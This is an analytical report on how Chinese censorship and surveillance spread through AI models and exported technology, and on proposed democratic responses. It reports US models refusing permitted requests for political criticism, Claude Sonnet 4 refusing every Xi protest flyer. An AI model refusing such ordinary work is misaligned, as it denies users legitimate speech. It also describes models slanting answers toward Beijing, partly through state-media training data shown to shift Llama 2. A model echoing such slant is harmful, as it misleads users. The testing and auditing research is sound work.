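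In one campaign, the attackers copied a website where Tibetans could send the Dalai Lama birthday greetings. Their version also offered an "encrypted chat app" that was malware and let them control the victim's device remotely. The other campaign used a fake "prayer check-in" page with an interactive map to collect visitors' locations, internet addresses and email addresses. Nobody knows how many people were deceived by either site. Cook blamed "CCP-linked actors" but did not give her evidence for that link, and nothing in her account suggests that the attackers needed AI.

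AI plays a larger part in the documents that the two Vanderbilt professors described, which concern GoLaxy, a firm with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures, and used AI to produce misleading content for audiences in places such as Hong Kong and Taiwan. Cook warned that someone could use the profiles for espionage or to tailor propaganda to individuals. The documents show that GoLaxy collected the information, but not that anyone used it against the people profiled. Members of Congress are also much better protected than exiles with relatives in China, so the profiling looks more like preparation for influence or spying than like repression.

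Cook reported that accounts on TikTok and Facebook posted a false video to smear Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, and that hundreds of comments in English and Urdu followed, apparently written by AI. Such comments are an easy way to make a smear look popular, but they don't necessarily persuade anyone. OpenAI rated the impact of the China-linked operations it had caught at only 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 6.

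### How censorship travels inside a model

AI models can carry Chinese censorship abroad without anybody targeting a particular person. Cook explains how in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (UnderReported China, early 2026). A company needs the CAC's approval to offer a model in China, so it has to make the model avoid forbidden subjects and follow official positions. It can put some of these limits in a filter around its online chatbot or train them into the model itself. Limits trained into the model remain when someone else downloads it.

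Censorship in Chinese AI models can spread abroad because many of the leading models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. A developer might take one of Alibaba's Qwen models, train it further on legal documents and sell the result as a research tool. The extra training improves its answers about law but may leave its answers about Taiwan unchanged, and the tool's users may not know that it is based on a Chinese model.

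Qwen models had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, and developers had built roughly 2,800 other models on them, including a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. Seven of the 13 most capable open-weight models at the time were Chinese.

Researchers have tried to uncover the rules models follow by getting them to reveal their reasoning. When a China Media Project researcher asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation, the model listed principles that included "Avoid any negative or critical statements". Its principles for the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for neutrality. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, so this does not prove what Alibaba's engineers wrote. The difference in how it treated China and the other countries is more informative than the exact wording.

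### Where people use DeepSeek

In UnderReported China's *China's DeepSeek*, Cook used a map from Microsoft's January 2026 report on AI adoption to examine the chatbot's reach. DeepSeek had a market share of at least 6% in 57 countries, 26 of which Freedom House rated Free or Partly Free. The table gives examples from her analysis.

| DeepSeek's share | Free | Partly Free | Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
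| Over 25% | – | – | China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%), Russia (43%) |
| 21–25% | – | – | Iran (25%), Syria (23%), Afghanistan, Myanmar |
| 16–20% | – | – | Ethiopia (18%), Zimbabwe (17%), Yemen, Iraq |
| 11–15% | South Africa | Kenya, Zambia, Malawi, Mozambique | Uganda, Tanzania, Angola, Venezuela |
| 6–10% | Ghana, Botswana, Spain, Canada | Nigeria, Indonesia, Philippines, Peru | Vietnam, Algeria, Rwanda |

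DeepSeek's highest shares are all in autocracies. Political sympathy may be one reason, but people in Russia, Cuba and Iran also have limited access to US chatbots. DeepSeek is free, and in many places it is the default chatbot on Huawei phones. Microsoft estimated that use in sub-Saharan Africa was two to four times the global average, partly because of Huawei's position there. But Xiaomi and Oppo, Chinese brands that sell far more phones abroad than Huawei, appear to prefer Google's Gemini for their international devices.

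These figures are shares of the chatbot market, so 17% may be few people in a country where chatbots are not widely used. They cover 2025, DeepSeek's first year of wide use. Microsoft also sells competing products. The figures leave out apps built on Chinese models. Those apps may matter more in Europe and North America, where few people use DeepSeek directly.

### Three European tests

UnderReported China compares three tests of what Chinese models tell their users.

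In February 2026, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service published the results of questioning DeepSeek on subjects that affect Estonia's security. DeepSeek's answer about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Its answer about whether Chinese technology was safe offered assurances and left out documented cases of hacking and espionage. Its answers about Estonia became more evasive as the questions moved closer to the present.

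Policy Genome, a non-profit, asked six models from different countries seven questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. DeepSeek's replies in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its replies in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or included misleading details.

The China Media Project carried out the most detailed study, which Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency published. It tested models from ten companies, including some that third-party developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of Chinese "information guidance". Some of the influence was subtle. When researchers asked Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, it favoured one linked to universities in Hong Kong and mainland China over independent groups abroad.

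These results show that the censorship goes well beyond subjects like the Tiananmen massacre and that it can persist in other companies' products. They are less useful for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because the testers deliberately chose sensitive subjects. Seven questions are also too few to rank models. Kimi's answers differed between its online and downloadable versions, and DeepSeek's changed between releases. Some developers reported that retraining had reduced the restrictions on China-related topics, though the China Media Project found the process incomplete.

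The three tests also examined only what models wrote, so they do not show whether the answers changed readers' beliefs. Cook warned that a default chatbot on cheap phones could influence public opinion before elections in countries such as Kenya and Peru. That is possible, but finding out would require studying voters.

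## What Cook asks democracies to do

In 2018 and 2019, Cook mostly recommended ways to keep foreign technology and money from Chinese censors and police. Her recommendations from 2025 and 2026 respond to AI tools that people outside China already use, and they rely more on disclosure and testing than on bans.

### Cutting off technology and money

In her 2018 testimony, Cook asked Congress to revive the Global Online Freedom Act, a bill introduced in every Congress from 2006 to 2014 but never passed. Under the bill, the Secretary of State would designate countries that restrict the internet, and US companies could no longer export anything to them that could be used for censorship or surveillance. Internet companies operating in those countries would have to report each year on how they protected human rights. Cook also wanted officials who review Chinese investments in the United States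 to consider whether the investor had taken part in abuses in China.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Chinese companies to its Entity List for their role in repression in Xinjiang, which means that exports to them need a licence. In an article for Freedom House that month, Dirks and Cook pointed out that several of these companies also sold tools for tracking key individuals outside Xinjiang. They wanted democracies to impose "Xinjiang-style sanctions" on companies that enable abuses anywhere in China. This follows from their research, since a sanction tied to Xinjiang would miss a company that only builds databases of petitioners in Zhejiang.

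They also urged investors to sell their stakes in such companies, including stakes held through pension and venture capital funds. They argued that losing capital could make police contracts less attractive. A House panel found that five US venture capital firms had put more than $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies linked to the CCP, according to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*.

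China Telecom's case is a partial test of divestment. In 2021 the US government barred Americans from trading its shares, and BlackRock and other foreign investors sold most of their stakes. Yet *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), from the US research group C4ADS, found that the company's Xinjiang subsidiary still ran at least four data centres in the region in March 2026. Divestment might work better on a private start-up, which needs foreign investors more than the state-owned China Telecom does.

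The United States has since gone further on investment. In May 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Treasury to add biotechnology to the technologies in which a 2025 law prohibits US investment abroad. That request concerned a type of technology, whereas Cook wanted reviewers to examine each company's conduct.

### Helping people get past censorship

In her 2018 testimony, Cook also called for a national AI strategy covering five to ten years. She said it should set out current research, opportunities, threats and gaps, but gave no further detail about its contents.

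Cook was much more specific about tools that let people in China reach blocked websites. Demand for them jumps during political crises, so she proposed an emergency fund to add server capacity quickly, and backed $2.5 million for this in a Senate spending bill. She also wanted funding to save and recirculate deleted posts, and to develop software that makes images WeChat's filters can't read, like those Citizen Lab had tested.

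Cook expected people who learned about censorship to change their behaviour. In a survey of the China Media Bulletin's readers in China, 55% said they had become more careful on Chinese social media and 18% said they had decided to support free expression or an activist. But these readers already sought out uncensored news, so the survey is weak evidence of how other Chinese internet users would react.

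Some US support for uncensored news has since shrunk. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), a report by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticised cuts to the broadcaster Voice of America and called for guaranteed funding for Radio Free Asia.

### US technology in Chinese policing

Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reported on an Associated Press (AP) investigation which found that US companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over about 25 years. The investigation drew on leaked emails, classified Chinese blueprints, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. In 2009, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, a national police system. Cisco claimed in a 2008 presentation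 that its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. IBM dismissed any such dealings as "old, stale interactions", and Cisco disputes the allegations against it.

In her 2018 testimony, Cook mostly describes foreign companies as giving in to Beijing's demands, as when Apple removed more than 600 apps that helped users reach blocked sites. The AP's evidence is more damaging because some companies sought police business. They used official phrases such as "stability maintenance" and "key persons" in their marketing.

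US sales slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and the outrage over Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have replaced some of the technology. The slowdown suggests that outside pressure had an effect, though it is hard to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of bad publicity or China's drive to buy domestic products. But Dell and VMware were still selling storage and cloud software to police and their data suppliers in Tibet and Xinjiang in 2022, and Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese police systems.

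Much of this trade may have been legal. The US banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban does not cover newer technologies or general-purpose products. The companies that responded to the AP said they had complied with the law. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist, said the cases raised concerns about "possible" violations but that he would need more facts.

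The House Democrats recommended tighter export controls and said that recent changes to the controls had put national security at risk. Their report describes Chinese surveillance in general terms and adds little evidence about particular US products. The C4ADS study is more useful on those products. Kondi searched about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved and picked out those that mentioned data centres.

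One was a surveillance system for a vocational school in Yanqi county, which cost about $113,000 under a contract from October 2024. The contract called for 15 Hikvision face scanners, five at the cafeteria and ten at building entrances, each able to store 50,000 faces. The system sends staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks a curfew. Ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards were to process the images.

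The C4ADS summary lists facial recognition hardware among the US technology at the school, but that hardware is from Hikvision, a Chinese company, and the American parts are the processors and graphics cards. Contracts like this also don't prove that the supplier installed what the buyer ordered. Kondi warned against drawing broader trends from the two case studies, though the wider set of documents also mentions US products repeatedly.

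### Can sanctions still work?

US export controls on AI chips did not cover the Yanqi graphics cards because the cards were too weak. Those controls target the powerful processors that companies use to train large models, and a school needs far less computing power to recognise its students' faces. Tighter limits on advanced chips would therefore do little to stop this kind of surveillance.

The Entity List, by contrast, restricts exports to named organisations, even of ordinary equipment. China Telecom was not on it when C4ADS published its study. The company faced restrictions on trading its shares and on US government contracts, but these did not stop its Xinjiang subsidiary from buying US hardware. Kondi recommended adding both companies to the list.

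Resale would still be a problem, because it is extremely hard to make sure that a chip stays with its declared buyer. Even authorised sales can go through intermediaries. IBM licensed a Shanghai firm to sell its i2 police analysis software in China, and leaked emails and marketing posts show Chinese agents selling it to police, including in Xinjiang. IBM said it had no record of a sale to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. Kondi proposed mandatory checks after delivery and clearer liability for exporters, which would at least make it riskier for them not to ask where their products end up.

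Open-weight models are even harder to control, because people can copy them without shipping anything. Chinese police can run DeepSeek's models on computers they already own, and sanctions on DeepSeek would not delete the copies developers elsewhere have downloaded. CyberScoop reported that a House panel that studied the company wanted stronger export controls, but also preparations in case those controls fail.

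Sanctions can still make surveillance more expensive, delay projects and stop US companies from profiting from them. But they are unlikely to leave Chinese police without usable technology, especially now that domestic suppliers are much stronger than they were in 2018.

### What the measures would cost

Cook did not estimate the cost of her proposals. Her broadest proposal is probably the export ban in the Global Online Freedom Act, because almost any computer or hard drive could be used for surveillance. Read literally, the ban would cover the graphics cards at Yanqi, but also much harmless trade. The US government has also had a financial interest in exports. In July 2025, 20 former officials and security experts criticised a deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China and gave the government 15% of the revenue.

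Cook accepted that her measures might cost US businesses money in the short term. Her reply was that complying with Beijing is expensive too, for three reasons:

- **Arbitrary decisions:** Facebook appeared to win approval for a Chinese subsidiary in July 2018, only for the registration notice to disappear within hours.
- **The cost of obeying:** Apple and Evernote had to move Chinese users' data to servers in China, and Toutiao would have to pay the extra censors it had promised.
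- **Distrust abroad:** Australia barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G network, and Google lost senior staff over its plans for a censored search engine.

These examples show that compliance harms companies, but not that the harm outweighs the profits. Cook also cited a 2016 survey in which 79% of US companies said China's internet restrictions hurt their business. But a company would suffer that harm even if it refused to comply. The AP found billions in sales, which suggests that many suppliers thought the business was worth it. Cook's argument is strongest for companies whose customers outside China care about privacy and can easily switch to a competitor.

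### Disclosure and audits for AI models

Cook's advice on AI began with influence operations. In September 2025 Cook called for a "baseline for transparency" and for platforms to work together. OpenAI and Meta had found and removed China-linked accounts, but it was unclear whether the same people were using other companies' tools. An operation that one company bans can move to another that doesn't look for it. Cook left open whether companies should agree on the baseline themselves or governments should impose it.

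Her 2026 proposals in UnderReported China concern the models themselves. Developers could be required to disclose which model an application is built on, so that a company buying a legal research tool would know if it contained Qwen. Public authorities would fund independent audits of high-impact systems, ideally every year and whatever country the model came from. Cook wrote that "existing and forthcoming" AI regulations should be strengthened in this way. She didn't examine what current EU or US law requires, so it is unclear how much of her disclosure proposal would be new.

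She also backed a proposal from the Swedish-funded study of Chinese models to use public money for retrained versions that developers could download for free. This would help small firms that can't afford to retrain models themselves. Schools and public media-literacy programmes would teach people how Beijing's controls affect AI answers. For democracies in Africa, Asia and Latin America, UnderReported China suggested auditing the AI preinstalled on imported phones and offering incentives for less censored alternatives. Researchers and civil society groups would run further tests before elections.

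### What an auditor would have to test

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs without trial. A single answer would reveal little, because models can respond differently each time and the answer may depend on the language of the question. The auditor would need to change one thing at a time, as the table shows.

| What changes | What a difference in the answers could indicate |
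|---|---|
| Language of the question | Different training data or rules for each language |
| Online chatbot or downloaded model | A filter around the chatbot |
| Original model or an app built on it | The effect of the app developer's retraining or instructions |
| Older or newer release | A change made in an update |
| Country named in the question | Special treatment of China |

With three languages, three versions and five attempts at each combination, this question produces 45 answers. A hundred questions would produce 4,500, and the auditor would have to start again after a major update. Software can do much of the scoring, but people who know the subject and the languages would still need to check it.

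An audit also needs a fair way to compare answers. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions in Chinese and English. They put each pair of answers into one language, removed the labels and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so the method did not favour Chinese answers.

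A difference between answers in two languages does not show which one is wrong, and two matching answers could omit the same fact. Companies could also remove the difference by internally translating every question into English. The auditor would therefore also have to check each answer against documented facts.

Testing only the version a company offers to developers could miss some censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes this limit in its method, and its manual tests found that censorship could also affect whole conversations. The safest way to check the AI on an imported phone would be to buy the phone in a local shop and test it as sold.

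### Are non-Chinese models a better choice?

Waight and colleagues also found that Chinese state media had influenced US models. In CulturaX, a public collection of text for training AI, they matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents to articles that the party-state had scripted or promoted. That was only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so developers could not remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

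To test whether such text changes a model, they further trained Meta's Llama 2 on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Results from commercial models were consistent with this: Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time and GPT-4o 84% of the time, as judged by another AI model.

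No outsider knows exactly what OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on, so the link between state media and the results from these companies' models is indirect. The models in the main study are also old, but the researchers repeated key tests on the newest models available at publication and got similar results. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Osmonbekov (2026) likewise noted in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that the findings do not show Beijing deliberately manipulating US companies' models.

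A separate problem is that US models sometimes refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models from US companies and DeepSeek for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about countries that punish such speech and 14% about freer countries, even though the testers connected from Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material.

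These findings weaken Cook's call for non-Chinese alternatives if it means that any US model will do. But Chinese and US models are still not equivalent. Chinese companies must satisfy the CAC, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found differences between Chinese and other models that market conditions and technical limits could not fully explain. The study was observational, so it could not prove that regulation caused these differences. A non-Chinese model avoids the CAC's direct control but may still have learned from Chinese state media.

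There is therefore a stronger case for auditing every model than for choosing one by nationality, and Cook had asked for audits "regardless of origin" before the Nature study came out. In the study, Waight and colleagues cited research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular training data without making a model worse, so publicly funded retrained versions would need their own audits, for quality as well as censorship.

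### Police surveillance in democracies

Cook says very little in her recommendations about how democracies should regulate their own surveillance. In her 2018 testimony, she asked the United States to uphold international privacy standards, but she did not propose limits on facial recognition or police databases in democratic countries there or in the 2019 article. Her 2025 and 2026 articles on AI do not discuss the subject.

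Her sanctions proposal would require governments to decide which uses of surveillance count as abuse and which are ordinary policing, because police in democracies also keep databases and buy cameras. Xinjiang's government has already exploited this similarity, telling the AP that the United States was "a true surveillance state". Detaining people for their religion or for peaceful protest is easy to classify as abuse, but a standard for predictive policing or live facial recognition would be much harder to write. A government that sanctioned Chinese companies under such a standard would also face pressure to apply it to its own police.
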